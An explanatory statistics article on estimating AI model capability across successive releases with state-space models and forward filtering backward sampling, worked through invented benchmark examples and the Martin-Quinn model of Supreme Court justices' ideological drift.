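# Tracking AI capability across model releases with state-space models and forward filtering backward sampling

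## Latent capability and incomplete evaluation records

A state-space model is a statistical model of a quantity that changes over time and that nobody can observe directly. Political scientists use such models to track judges' views, and education researchers use them to track children's reading ability. AI capability poses a similar problem. Developers publish dated versions of their models, called releases, and successive releases in one line, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, form a release chain. Evaluators have some scores for each release on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. They try to infer from those scores how capable the release is and how much capability has changed since the previous one.

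Forward filtering backward sampling (FFBS) is an algorithm for state-space models. It draws many complete histories of the hidden quantity, each plausible given the data, to show the range of paths it may have taken. Statisticians have long used FFBS in other fields. No published study appears to have applied it to successive AI releases, although these come in a known order and their scores are noisy and incomplete.

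### Why average scores mislead

*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic record of AI evaluation as a table with a row for each model and a column for each test item. Most entries are missing because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. The invented table below shows how these gaps affect a release chain.

| Release | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D | Average of available scores |
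|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (January) | 82% | 38% | – | – | 60% |
| 2 (March) | – | 50% | – | – | 50% |
| 3 (September) | – | 69% | 23% | – | 46% |
| 4 (November) | – | – | 38% | 18% | 28% |

Nine of the sixteen cells are empty. The average falls with every release because the evaluators moved to harder tests as the models improved. Wherever two releases took the same test, the later one did better. Releases 1 and 4 have no test in common, so the gap between their averages mixes the change in the models with the change in the tests, and we can't separate the two from those two rows alone. Real records have a similar pattern. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, for instance, older models were tested only on the earlier problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Data* warns that which results are missing is itself informative, since newer models tend to be more capable.

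*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) uses simulations to measure how ranking by average score goes wrong when results are missing. In one of four simulated settings, eight security products were tested against six kinds of cyberattack, with a third of the pairings missing and some products tested mostly against easy attacks. The ranking by average score correlated at 0.81 with the true ranking and put the third-best product first. An item response model, which estimates the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each system, recovered the true order. Because Kang generated the data from the same kind of model, the simulation is good evidence against averaging but weaker evidence that an item response model would do as well on real scores.

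### Latent capability and the item response curve

Latent capability is the unobserved quantity assumed to drive a model's scores on many tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics and care little about its score on any particular mathematics benchmark. That score can be misleading if the questions appeared in the model's training data or the answer key contains errors. Anyone who publishes a leaderboard already relies on the idea of latent capability. Hardy (2026) points out that people who rank models implicitly claim that differences in score reflect differences in an underlying quantity.

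Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human test-takers, ties capability to scores through an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability and difficulty lie on the same scale, and the expected score is 50% when they are equal. The slope sets how sharply the score rises as capability passes difficulty. Suppose Release 3 has a capability of 1.8, and Test B has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the expected score is 1/1.45, or 69%. On Test C, with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, the difference is −1.2 and the expected score drops to 23%. The curve flattens at both ends, so a test that is far too easy or hard for a release provides little information about that release's capability.

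An analyst can also use the curve to infer positions on the scale from scores. Release 3 is 1.3 units above Release 1 on Test B, and Release 4 is 0.7 units above Release 3 on Test C. Releases 1 and 4 have no test in common, but each shares one with Release 3, so the analyst can add the two differences and place Release 4 2 units above Release 1.

This calculation is easier than the real task because it assumes every slope is 1. An analyst with real data must also estimate the slopes, which requires more overlap. Kang's simulations had at least two tests for each system and at least three systems for each test; in the table above, only Test B has three releases. The scale also has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty does not change the predicted scores, so the analyst needs an anchor, a value or test fixed in advance to set the scale.

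A deeper assumption is that a single number can represent a system's capability. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, comparisons across different sets of questions depend on the statistical model fitting the data, and a system that beats its rival at mathematics but loses to it at coding violates the required pattern. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a capability scale on this curve in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They concede that a single number cannot capture everything and use one for simplicity.

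### The state equation and the observation equation

Nothing in the item response curve refers to time. It would fit the four releases equally well in any order. A state-space model brings time in by joining two equations. The state equation describes how capability moves between releases:

capability of release t = capability of release t−1 + drift + random change, where the random change has mean 0 and variance W

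The observation equation describes how scores arise from capability:

score of release t on a test = expected score from the curve + measurement error, where the error has mean 0 and variance V

Drift is the expected change in capability from one release to the next. The process variance, W, measures the unpredictable part of that change. Capability improves steadily when W is small and moves in jumps when W is large. The observation variance, V, measures how far scores scatter around the value that capability implies. When releases are unevenly spaced, as in the table, the analyst can let both drift and W grow with the time between releases.

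*Dynamic Bayesian Item Response Model with Decomposition (D-BIRD)* (2025) combines the two halves in this way for learners. The probability of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty, and ability changes by a random step between occasions. For AI, Truong and colleagues report that developers routinely release new versions without calibrating them against their predecessors. In one example, the estimated ability of GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 with the November update. An analyst who had assumed a firm upward drift and a small W would not have expected the fall and, with few scores, might have dismissed it as noise.

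Analysts usually fit these models by Bayesian methods, which treat every unknown as having a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution an analyst gives an unknown before seeing the new data, and the posterior is the distribution after the data update the prior. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. In *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) estimated the success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions at 47%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 49%. They argue that such intervals matter most near a safety threshold. If the threshold is 25%, a score of 24.9% is hardly more reassuring than one of 25.1%, and a score without an interval gives no guidance on how to respond to either result.

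Luettgau and colleagues answer the common objection that the choice of prior is subjective. They argue that the analyst has to state the prior openly, so that others can attack it, and that treating all performance levels as equally likely is also an assumption, often an implausible one. This is a fair reply, but how much the choice matters depends on how much data there is. In a release chain, the state equation sets the prior for each new release to the previous estimate plus drift. Twenty good scores will overwhelm that prior, but a single score may not.

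### Three sources of error in a score

V is a single number, but a score can differ from the underlying capability for several reasons, which call for different remedies. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) distinguishes variation across repeated runs, across samples of questions, and across prompts and scoring systems.

A model's score can change from run to run because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes three runs of each model on each benchmark with only the random seed changed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, though on one benchmark of 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points. Results can still change when the temperature, which controls the randomness, is set to zero. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI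 agents that do web development, 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs of the same coding model at temperature zero. Flips in opposite directions partly cancel in the total score, and averaging more runs reduces the error further.

Running models more times on the same questions does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly, each giving the same answers on every run. Another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse their order, because each total has a standard deviation of about 5. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore separates benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy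 across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Much of this error cancels when two models answer the same questions and the evaluator compares them question by question. Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if the evaluator ignores the pairing. With pairing, and with several answers averaged for each question, 2 to 4 points are enough. Evaluators lose this advantage when the tests change between releases.

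Test setups differ in prompt wording, available tools and how much thinking the model is allowed. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B disagreed in correctness 6.6% of the time when a question was repeated with the same wording, and 17.2% of the time when it was reworded. For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the setup also includes a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and recover from mistakes. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook treats the model and scaffold together as the thing tested, because an ability estimate attributed to the model alone would partly reflect the scaffold.

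For a release chain, test setup is probably the most troublesome source of error, because its effects persist. If a developer tests Release 4 with more thinking time than Release 3 had, all of Release 4's scores may rise together, and the rise will recur in repeat runs and on fresh questions. An analyst who models every kind of error with a single observation variance, V, will attribute the rise to capability.

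### What a model of time could add

Filtering estimates a release's capability from the scores available up to its release date, so it suits decisions made that day. For a history of capability, smoothing is suitable because it uses the whole record, including later scores that can correct earlier estimates.

Release 2 has one score, 50%. If it had scored 35% instead, the curve alone would have placed it slightly below its predecessor. In March, an analyst using a state equation would have raised that estimate somewhat, towards the expected improvement. By November, the analyst would also know that Release 3 had scored 69% on the same test. If capability in this line tends to change gradually, the later score is a good reason to suspect that the 35% came from a poor run. It is a much weaker reason if capability changes in jumps, and the GPT-3.5 case shows that setbacks can be real.

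If Release 5 has no scores at all, the state equation places it near 3.2, because the three steps between Releases 1 and 4 averaged about 0.7 units. The software will also report a credible interval, but both the estimate and the interval rest on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Truong and colleagues note that models of gradual drift cannot anticipate abrupt interventions such as a change in the mix of training data, and a new release may well involve one. Ho and colleagues leave time out of their model, so an assumed trend cannot explain any rise in their estimates over the years. However, their model also cannot use neighbouring releases to inform the estimate for a release with few scores.

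The main question about using state-space models for AI releases is when a model of change over time adds information that the scores alone lack, rather than only an assumption.

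## Forward filtering backward sampling on four releases

We can work through FFBS by hand on an invented chain of four releases, one of them untested. The example shows how FFBS turns scores into a history of capability, and how much of that history comes from the scores and how much from the state equation.

### Where the algorithm comes from

The forward half of FFBS comes from engineering. In *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, Kalman (1960) set out a way to track a changing system from noisy measurements. Each new measurement updates the previous estimate, so the old data aren't needed again. Engineers soon used the Kalman filter widely, for instance to calculate spacecraft orbits, but statisticians were slower to adopt it. In the 1970s and 1980s, Jeff Harrison, Mike West and others built a school of Bayesian forecasting around the dynamic linear model (DLM),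 a state-space model in which both equations are linear and all errors are normally distributed. For a DLM, Kalman's formulas give the exact posterior for the current state if the analyst knows the drift and the variances.

Analysts rarely know the variances. In the early 1990s statisticians began to estimate them by Gibbs sampling, which draws each group of unknowns in turn, given the current values of the others, until the draws represent the joint posterior. Some early versions redrew the hidden state at one time point while holding the others fixed. This is very slow when the state changes little from step to step, because each new draw must stay close to the neighbouring states. If W were 0.01, for example, the draw for an untested release in the middle of a chain would typically fall within about 0.07 points of the midpoint between its neighbours. If the data left the level of the whole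 chain uncertain by several points, the sampler would have to cover that range in tiny steps.

Two 1994 papers, one by Chris Carter and Robert Kohn and the other by Frühwirth-Schnatter, solved the problem by drawing the whole trajectory at once. In *Data Augmentation and Dynamic Linear Models*, Frühwirth-Schnatter used the name forward-filtering-backward-sampling and proved that the conditions for convergence hold for a class of dynamic linear models with unknown variances. De Jong and Shephard soon proposed, in *The simulation smoother for time series models*, drawing the model's random disturbances instead of its states, which avoids some numerical breakdowns. An analyst can use either algorithm to sample from the same model's posterior.

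### The model and the scores

Let θₜ stand for the latent capability of release t, yₜ for its score and d for the drift. N(m, C) denotes a normal distribution with mean m and variance C. The state equation and the observation equation are then:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + d + wₜ, with wₜ drawn from N(0, W)

yₜ = θₜ + vₜ, with vₜ drawn from N(0, Vₜ)

V has a subscript because some tests are more precise than others. In a general DLM the state can be several numbers, and matrices carry them forward in time and convert them into expected scores. Here it is one number per release. The equations also assume the scores are already on the capability scale, since percentages that follow an S-shaped curve need a further step.

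All the numbers in this example are invented. The drift is 4 points per release and W is 4, so the unpredictable part of each step has a standard deviation of 2 points. Before seeing any data, the analyst therefore expects about 95% of steps to gain between 0 and 8 points. The prior for release 1 is N(140, 16). Release 1 scores 142 with V = 4. Release 2 scores 147 on a shorter and noisier test with V = 12. Nobody tests release 3. Release 4 scores 157 with V = 4.

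### Filtering forward

For each release the filter first makes a forecast from the previous release. The forecast has mean aₜ and variance Rₜ:

aₜ = mₜ₋₁ + d

Rₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + W

Here mₜ₋₁ and Cₜ₋₁ are the mean and variance that the filter reached for the previous release. For release 1 the prior serves as the forecast. The filter then uses the new score to correct the forecast:

Kₜ = Rₜ / (Rₜ + Vₜ)

mₜ = aₜ + Kₜ(yₜ − aₜ)

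Cₜ = (1 − Kₜ)Rₜ

The Kalman gain Kₜ is the share of the surprise that the analyst accepts as a real difference in capability. It is close to 1 when the forecast is vague and the test is precise, and close to 0 in the opposite case. If a release has no score, the filter skips the correction and keeps the forecast, so mₜ = aₜ and Cₜ = Rₜ.

| Release | Forecast mean | Forecast variance | Gain | Filtered mean | Filtered variance |
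|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 16 | 16/20 = 0.8 | 140 + 0.8 × 2 = 141.6 | 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 |
| 2 | 141.6 + 4 = 145.6 | 3.2 + 4 = 7.2 | 7.2/19.2 = 0.375 | 145.6 + 0.375 × 1.4 = 146.125 | 0.625 × 7.2 = 4.5 |
| 3 | 146.125 + 4 = 150.125 | 4.5 + 4 = 8.5 | no score | 150.125 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 150.125 + 4 = 154.125 | 8.5 + 4 = 12.5 | 12.5/16.5 = 0.7576 | 154.125 + 0.7576 × 2.875 = 156.303 | 0.2424 × 12.5 = 3.030 |

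Release 2 scores 1.4 points above its forecast, but the test is noisy, so the filter raises the estimate by only about half a point. At release 3 the variance nearly doubles, from 4.5 to 8.5, because capability takes another random step and there is no score to narrow the range. By release 4 the forecast is so uncertain that the filter moves the estimate three-quarters of the way from the forecast to the observed score.

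If a release has several scores, the analyst applies the correction once for each, without a new forecast in between. Two scores with V = 4 carry as much information as one with V = 2, but only if their errors are independent. The errors are not independent when both scores come from the same flawed test setup.

The filtered variances depend on V, on W and on which releases have scores, but not on the scores themselves. If release 4 had scored 137 instead of 157, the result would have been more than four standard deviations below the forecast. The filter would have lowered the estimate to 141.15, but the variance would still have been 3.03. A narrow interval therefore does not show that the model fits. To test the fit, analysts divide each forecast error by its standard deviation, the square root of Rₜ + Vₜ, and check whether the results look like draws from N(0, 1). In the example they are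 0.45, 0.32 and 0.71. None is unusually large, but three values are too few to test the fit properly.

### Smoothing backward

Release 4 did better than the filter had forecast. Part of that surprise probably belongs to release 3, which may also have been better than its forecast. Smoothing passes the information back along the chain. It starts from the filtered result for the last release, which already uses all the data, and works towards the first:

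Bₜ = Cₜ / Rₜ₊₁

sₜ = mₜ + Bₜ(sₜ₊₁ − aₜ₊₁)

Sₜ = Cₜ + Bₜ²(Sₜ₊₁ − Rₜ₊₁)

The smoothed mean and variance are sₜ and Sₜ, and Bₜ is the share of the next release's revision that passes back to release t.

For release 3, B = 8.5/12.5 = 0.68. The mean is 150.125 + 0.68 × (156.303 − 154.125) = 151.606, and the variance is 8.5 + 0.4624 × (3.030 − 12.5) = 4.121.

For release 2, B = 4.5/8.5 = 0.5294. The mean is 146.125 + 0.5294 × (151.606 − 150.125) = 146.909, and the variance is 4.5 + 0.2803 × (4.121 − 8.5) = 3.273.

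For release 1, B = 3.2/7.2 = 0.4444. The mean is 141.6 + 0.4444 × (146.909 − 145.6) = 142.182, and the variance is 3.2 + 0.1975 × (3.273 − 7.2) = 2.424.

| Release | Score | V | Filtered mean | Filtered variance | Smoothed mean | Smoothed variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 4 | 141.60 | 3.20 | 142.18 | 2.42 |
| 2 | 147 | 12 | 146.13 | 4.50 | 146.91 | 3.27 |
| 3 | – | – | 150.13 | 8.50 | 151.61 | 4.12 |
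| 4 | 157 | 4 | 156.30 | 3.03 | 156.30 | 3.03 |

Smoothing helps release 3 the most. Although nobody has tested release 3, its variance falls by half, and its 95% credible interval narrows from 144.4–155.8 to 147.6–155.6. Release 4 gains nothing because no later release exists. In practice, people usually want to know most about the newest release, and smoothing cannot improve its estimate until the next release arrives.

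An analyst can also predict the score that release 3 would have received. In *Amortized Bayesian Inference for Actigraph Time Sheet Data from Mobile Devices*, Zhou and Banerjee (2026) predict missing values in activity-tracker records where more than half of the cells are empty. They compute the posterior from the observed cells alone, draw trajectories from it, and only then generate values for the missing cells. On a test with V = 4, release 3's score would have the distribution N(151.61, 8.12), with a 95% interval of roughly 146 to 157. The variance includes both measurement error and uncertainty about capability. Feeding the predicted score back into the filter as data would count the same information twice.

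Both the prediction and the skipped update assume that the score for release 3 is missing for a reason unrelated to its value. If a developer had tested release 3 and withheld a bad result, the smoothed estimate of 151.61 would be too high, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

### Drawing a whole trajectory

Smoothing gives a mean and a variance for each release, whereas FFBS draws one complete history. In the backward half, FFBS draws the last state from its filtered distribution, then draws each earlier state given the one just drawn (Lopes 2026, *NDLM* lecture notes).

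For release 4 the filtered distribution is N(156.30, 3.03). Suppose the draw is 157, which happens to equal the score. The distribution for release 3 given that draw has mean hₜ and variance Hₜ:

hₜ = mₜ + Bₜ(θₜ₊₁ − aₜ₊₁)

Hₜ = (1 − Bₜ)Cₜ

The mean is 150.125 + 0.68 × (157 − 154.125) = 152.08, and the variance is 0.32 × 8.5 = 2.72. The algorithm therefore draws release 3's capability from N(152.08, 2.72).

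These formulas are the filter's correction step in another form. If release 4 has a capability of 157 and the drift is 4, release 3 should have been at 153, give or take a random step with variance W = 4. The algorithm therefore treats 153 as a score for release 3 with measurement variance W. The gain is 8.5/(8.5 + 4) = 0.68, as before.

Suppose the draw for release 3 is 151. Release 2 then has a mean of 146.125 + 0.5294 × (151 − 150.125) = 146.59 and a variance of 0.4706 × 4.5 = 2.12. If the draw for release 2 is 148, release 1 has a mean of 141.6 + 0.4444 × (148 − 145.6) = 142.67 and a variance of 0.5556 × 3.2 = 1.78. If the draw for release 1 is 143, the sampled trajectory for releases 1 to 4 is 143, 148, 151, 157.

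When the algorithm draws release 2, it uses the draw for release 3 but ignores both the draw and the score for release 4. It can do so because capability in this model depends on the past only through the previous release. Once release 3's capability is fixed, release 4 holds no further information about release 2. *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for System Identification* (2015) expresses the same property as a factorisation of the joint posterior. For four releases it reads:

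p(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, θ₄ | all scores) = p(θ₄ | all scores) × p(θ₃ | θ₄, scores up to release 3) × p(θ₂ | θ₃, scores up to release 2) × p(θ₁ | θ₂, score of release 1)

Each factor is a normal distribution whose mean and variance come from the forward pass. Drawing from the factors in turn gives an exact draw from the left-hand side. If the analyst knows V and W, the forward pass needs to run only once, and each further trajectory requires four random numbers.

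### Did release 3 improve on release 2?

Drawing each release separately from its smoothed distribution gives correct draws for each release but incorrect combinations of them. If release 3 was better than its estimate, release 2 probably was too, because the model links them through a step of limited size. Separate draws ignore that link and can pair a high value for release 2 with a low value for release 3. *Auxiliary MCMC samplers for parallelisable inference in high-dimensional latent dynamical systems* (Corenflos and Särkkä, 2023) calls the release-by-release task marginal smoothing and recovering whole trajectories pathwise smoothing.

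The difference matters when comparing two releases. The smoothed means of releases 2 and 3 differ by 4.70 points. Their covariance is B₂ × S₃ = 0.5294 × 4.121 = 2.18, a correlation of 0.59. The variance of the gain is therefore 3.27 + 4.12 − 2 × 2.18 = 3.03, and the probability that release 3 improved on release 2 is 99.7%. Separate draws would omit the covariance, so the variance would be 7.39 and the probability 95.8%. The estimated probability that release 3 was no better would then be about twelve times too high.

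When the variances are known, a formula answers this question without simulation. Trajectories are useful for questions that have no simple formula, such as whether capability ever fell from one release to the next, or which release brought the largest gain. In the trajectory above, capability never fell, and the largest gain, 6 points, came with release 4. An analyst checks several thousand trajectories in the same way and reports the share in which each answer holds.

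The 99.7% probability that the untested release improved on the one before deserves suspicion, because most of it comes from the model's assumptions. A drift of 4 with W = 4 already implies a 97.7% chance that any given release improves on the one before, and the scores raised that figure by only two percentage points.

Even if the analyst sets the drift to zero, so that the model begins with a 50% chance of improvement at each step, the same three scores give a 96.9% probability that release 3 beat release 2. The scores of 147 and 157 are good evidence that capability rose between releases 2 and 4, but they cannot show at which step. The smoothed gain between those two releases is 9.39 points, and the model splits it equally between the two steps because two moderate steps are more probable under a normal distribution than one large step and one tiny one. The evaluators could have recorded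 the same three scores if release 3 had been a cheaper version of release 2 with no gain in capability and the whole improvement had come with release 4.

Drawing more trajectories with FFBS does not reduce this uncertainty. With 10,000 trajectories, the average for release 3 will typically be within about 0.02 points of 151.61, but the 95% interval will still be eight points wide. The Kalman filter and smoother give the same means and variances without random draws. FFBS is a way of computing the posterior, which depends only on the scores, the prior and the two equations.

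### Estimating V and W

So far the analyst has known V and W. In practice they are unknown too, and FFBS becomes one step in a Gibbs sampler. *A unified approach to mortality modelling using state-space framework* (2016) gives pseudocode for such a loop, which alternates between drawing a hidden index of mortality and drawing the model's fixed parameters. For a release chain with a known drift, the loop runs as follows:

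1. Choose starting values for V and W.
2. Run the filter forward with those values and draw one trajectory backward.
3. Draw a new W, given the trajectory.
4. Draw a new V, given the trajectory and the scores.
5. Return to step 2 with the new values, and repeat several thousand times.

The analyst discards the early rounds, which still reflect the starting values, and checks that the later ones have stabilized. Each remaining round gives a trajectory and its accompanying V and W. The spread of the trajectories then includes both the uncertainty about the variances and the uncertainty about capability that remains when the variances are fixed.

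Steps 3 and 4 are easy once a trajectory is available. Analysts often give a variance an inverse-gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers with parameters α and β and mean β/(α − 1). The prior for W might have α = 2 and β = 4, so its mean is 4. Given a trajectory, the updated distribution for W is also inverse-gamma. The parameter α increases by half the number of steps in the trajectory, and β increases by half the sum of the squared differences between those steps and the drift.

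In the trajectory 143, 148, 151, 157, the gains are 5, 3 and 6. They differ from the drift by 1, −1 and 2, and the squares of these differences sum to 6. The new parameters are α = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and β = 4 + 3 = 7, which give a mean of 2.8. The sampler draws W from the distribution with these parameters.

To update V, the sampler compares the trajectory with the scores. V now stands for the variance of the more precise test, and release 2's test has three times that variance. The scores differ from the trajectory by −1 for release 1, −1 for release 2 and 0 for release 4. Dividing the squared differences by 1, 3 and 1 and adding the results gives 1.33. With the same prior as for W, α becomes 3.5 and β becomes 4.67, so the mean is 1.87. Release 3 has no score, so it contributes nothing to V, but its drawn capability is used to calculate W.

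A fixed ratio between the noise of two tests is an assumption, and V can vary unexpectedly. Fonseca, Lobo and Schmidt (2021), in *Dynamical non-Gaussian modelling of spatial processes*, fitted a DLM to daily ozone readings from 61 places in the United Kingdom and found that the unexplained variance peaked in June and July. They then gave the variance its own state equation, which is feasible with months of daily readings from many places but hardly feasible with a handful of scores.

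*Bayesian State-Space Modeling and Model-Based Counterfactual Analysis of Dynamic Income Distributions* (2026) gives two reasons to use FFBS inside the loop instead of updating the states one by one: a single pass produces an exact draw of the whole trajectory, and successive rounds are less correlated. *Dynamic Bayesian Learning for Spatiotemporal Mechanistic Models* (2022) reports much faster convergence with FFBS than with standard Gibbs routines.

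Simpson, Niemi and Roy (2014), in *Ancillarity-Sufficiency or not; Interweaving to improve MCMC estimation of the DLM*, warn that even with FFBS, the standard loop can move very slowly for some parameter values, especially with long series. This happens because the sampler alternates between drawing W and drawing the trajectory. When W is close to zero, FFBS draws a trajectory whose steps hardly depart from the drift. Given that trajectory, the sampler then draws another W close to zero, and it can remain there for many rounds.

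One way to avoid this is to update the parameters without first fixing a trajectory. *A Hybrid NUTS-Gibbs Sampler with State Space Marginalization* (2026) uses the forward pass to average over all possible trajectories while updating some of the unknowns, then runs the backward pass to draw the states. For long series, Corenflos and Särkkä describe versions that process many time points in parallel on graphics chips. Release chains are short enough for an ordinary laptop, but because they are short, they contain little information about W.

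### How far W decides the answer

The next table repeats the calculation for the untested release with three values of W. The scores, the drift, the prior for release 1 and the measurement variances stay the same.

| W | Filtered mean and variance, release 3 | Smoothed mean and variance, release 3 | 95% interval after smoothing | Probability that release 3 improved on release 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
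| 1 | 149.96, 4.11 | 151.33, 2.26 | 148.4 to 154.3 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 150.13, 8.50 | 151.61, 4.12 | 147.6 to 155.6 | 99.7% |
| 16 | 150.46, 23.38 | 151.83, 10.78 | 145.4 to 158.3 | 94.0% |

The smoothed mean moves by only half a point, because release 3 lies between two tested releases and every version of the model interpolates between them. The interval more than doubles in width, from 5.9 points to 12.9. From the same scores, an analyst who chose W = 1 would conclude that release 3 was almost certainly below 155, but one who chose W = 16 could not.

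The choice of W can also change the direction of a finding. Suppose release 2 had scored 135 instead of 147, seven points below release 1, and the analyst had to report before seeing any later scores. With W = 1, the model attributes most of the drop to noise and still estimates that release 2 was 3.3 points more capable than release 1. With W = 4, the estimated gain shrinks to 1.8 points, and with W = 16 it becomes a loss of 1.4 points. All three estimates are defensible because the test for release 2 was noisy.

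The data in this example give little help in choosing W. The three original scores are 1.9 times as probable under W = 1 as under W = 16, and only 1.1 times as probable under W = 1 as under W = 4, so they would do little to change a firm prior view. In the Gibbs loop above, the prior contributed 2 to the parameter α and the three steps of the chain contributed 1.5, so the prior had more influence than the data even though the sampler treated the drawn capabilities as known.

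Estimates of W improve slowly as the chain gets longer. Even if capability were directly visible, an estimate from three steps would have a standard error of about 80% of W. With thirty steps it would still be about 26%, and noisy scores increase the error further. An analyst with a short chain should therefore report the results for several values of W, or at least state the prior and show how the answer changes with it. If the analyst reports a single interval from one unexplained W, readers can't judge how much of its width comes from the choice of W.

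Knowledge from outside the scores can sometimes help set W for a particular step. The yearly flow of the Nile at Aswan, a standard data set for these models, fell abruptly at the end of the nineteenth century, around when work began on the first Aswan dam. With a constant W, the filter's forecasts take until about 1907 to reach the new level. If the analyst makes W twelve times larger for 1898 and 1899 only, the forecasts reach it by 1900. Similarly, a developer's announcement that a release comes from a new training run, rather than from further tuning of the old model, could justify a larger W for that step. The analyst would still have to decide how much larger, and should do so before looking at the new release's scores.

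## Supreme Court justices: comparing scores when the questions change

The four-release example placed every score on one scale from the start. Researchers who study the US Supreme Court cannot do that, because the Court hears new cases every term (the working year that begins each October). They still want to know whether a justice has become more liberal or conservative over a career. Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, addressed this problem with a state-space model and FFBS. They still publish the resulting scores, which now run from the 1937 term to the 2024 term.

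A justice's share of liberal votes in each term has the same flaw as an average benchmark score, because it depends on the cases as well as the justice's views. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a hypothetical moderate, Justice B, who accepts police searches made with a warrant and rejects those made without one. If nine of the ten searches in her first term lacked a warrant, she sides with the defendant 90% of the time. If nine of the ten in her second term had one, the figure drops to 10%, although her views haven't changed.

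### From votes to positions

Martin and Quinn used 3,450 cases from the 47 terms between 1953 and 1999, in which 29 justices took part. They left out unanimous cases because those don't show how the justices differ. They coded a vote to reverse the lower court's decision as 1 and a vote to affirm as 0. The number of cases per term ranged from 40 to 104. At most nine justices sit on a case, so more than two-thirds of the cells in the table of justices and cases are empty.

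Each justice has a position θ on a line from liberal (low) to conservative (high), and the position can differ from term to term. For justice j and case k in term t, the vote depends on a hidden quantity z:

z = αₖ + βₖθₜⱼ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, 1)

The variable z is the value the justice attaches to reversing minus the value of affirming, and the justice votes to reverse when z is positive. The probability of that vote is Φ(αₖ + βₖθₜⱼ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shape much like the item response curve. The slope is β. The cut point, −α/β, is the position at which a justice is equally likely to vote either way, and it corresponds to the difficulty of a test. Unlike the slope of an ordinary test, β can be negative, because reversing is the liberal outcome in some cases and the conservative outcome in others.

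In a hypothetical case with α = −0.5 and β = 1, the cut point is 0.5. A justice at 0.5 has a 50% chance of voting to reverse, one at 1.5 has an 84% chance, and one at −0.5 has a 16% chance.

### A random walk for each justice

Each justice's position follows a random walk, which is the earlier state equation with zero drift. Martin and Quinn describe this as a middle way between two implausible assumptions, that justices never change and that their views in one term are unrelated to their views in the next. They set the process variance W at 0.1 for almost every justice, so a position typically changes by about 0.3 units in one term and 1 unit over ten terms.

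Martin and Quinn chose W by judgement rather than estimating it. For William Douglas, a very liberal justice who heard few cases near the end of his career, they used 0.001. That gives the drift in his score over twenty terms a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a flat line for Douglas would not be evidence that his views were stable.

Martin and Quinn fixed the observation variance at 1 because votes alone cannot determine the unit of the scale. Votes cannot determine its direction either, since reversing the sign of every position and every slope gives the same probabilities. To set the direction, they gave nine justices informative priors for the term before each joined. The prior means were −3 for Douglas, −2 for Marshall and Brennan, −1 for Fortas, 1 for Harlan and Frankfurter, 2 for Rehnquist, and 2.5 for Scalia and Thomas, all with a variance of 0.1. The other twenty justices had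 a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Martin and Quinn consider these priors fairly mild because they apply only to the start of a career. But the priors also set the relative positions of justices from different eras before the model uses any votes. For example, they place Fortas, who joined the Court in 1965, 3.5 units from Thomas, who joined in 1991.

FFBS is the third step of a Gibbs sampler:

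1. Draw z for every vote, given the positions and the case parameters. It must be above zero for a vote to reverse and below zero for a vote to affirm.
2. Draw α and β for every case, given the z values and the positions.
3. Draw each justice's whole career with FFBS, given the z values and the case parameters.

The first step is needed because a DLM requires normally distributed measurements and a vote is only a yes or a no, a problem the four-release example avoided. Once z has a value, z − α = βθ + ε is an ordinary observation equation, and each case supplies one noisy measurement of the justice's position. Martin and Quinn ran 200,000 rounds after discarding the first 20,000, which took more than six days. They now produce the annual scores with a function in MCMCpack, a public software package, according to the website Martin-Quinn Scores (2022).

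### Which justices moved

Harry Blackmun, whom President Nixon appointed in 1970, moved furthest. He began well to the right of centre and retired well to the left, and the probability that he was further right in 1980 than in his first term was 0.00 to two decimal places. Marshall, Brennan, Stevens and Souter also moved left, while Black, Frankfurter and Thomas moved right. John Harlan was almost certainly further right in 1964 than in 1954, but the probability that he was further right in 1970 than in 1954 was only 55%, so he seems to have moved right and then back.

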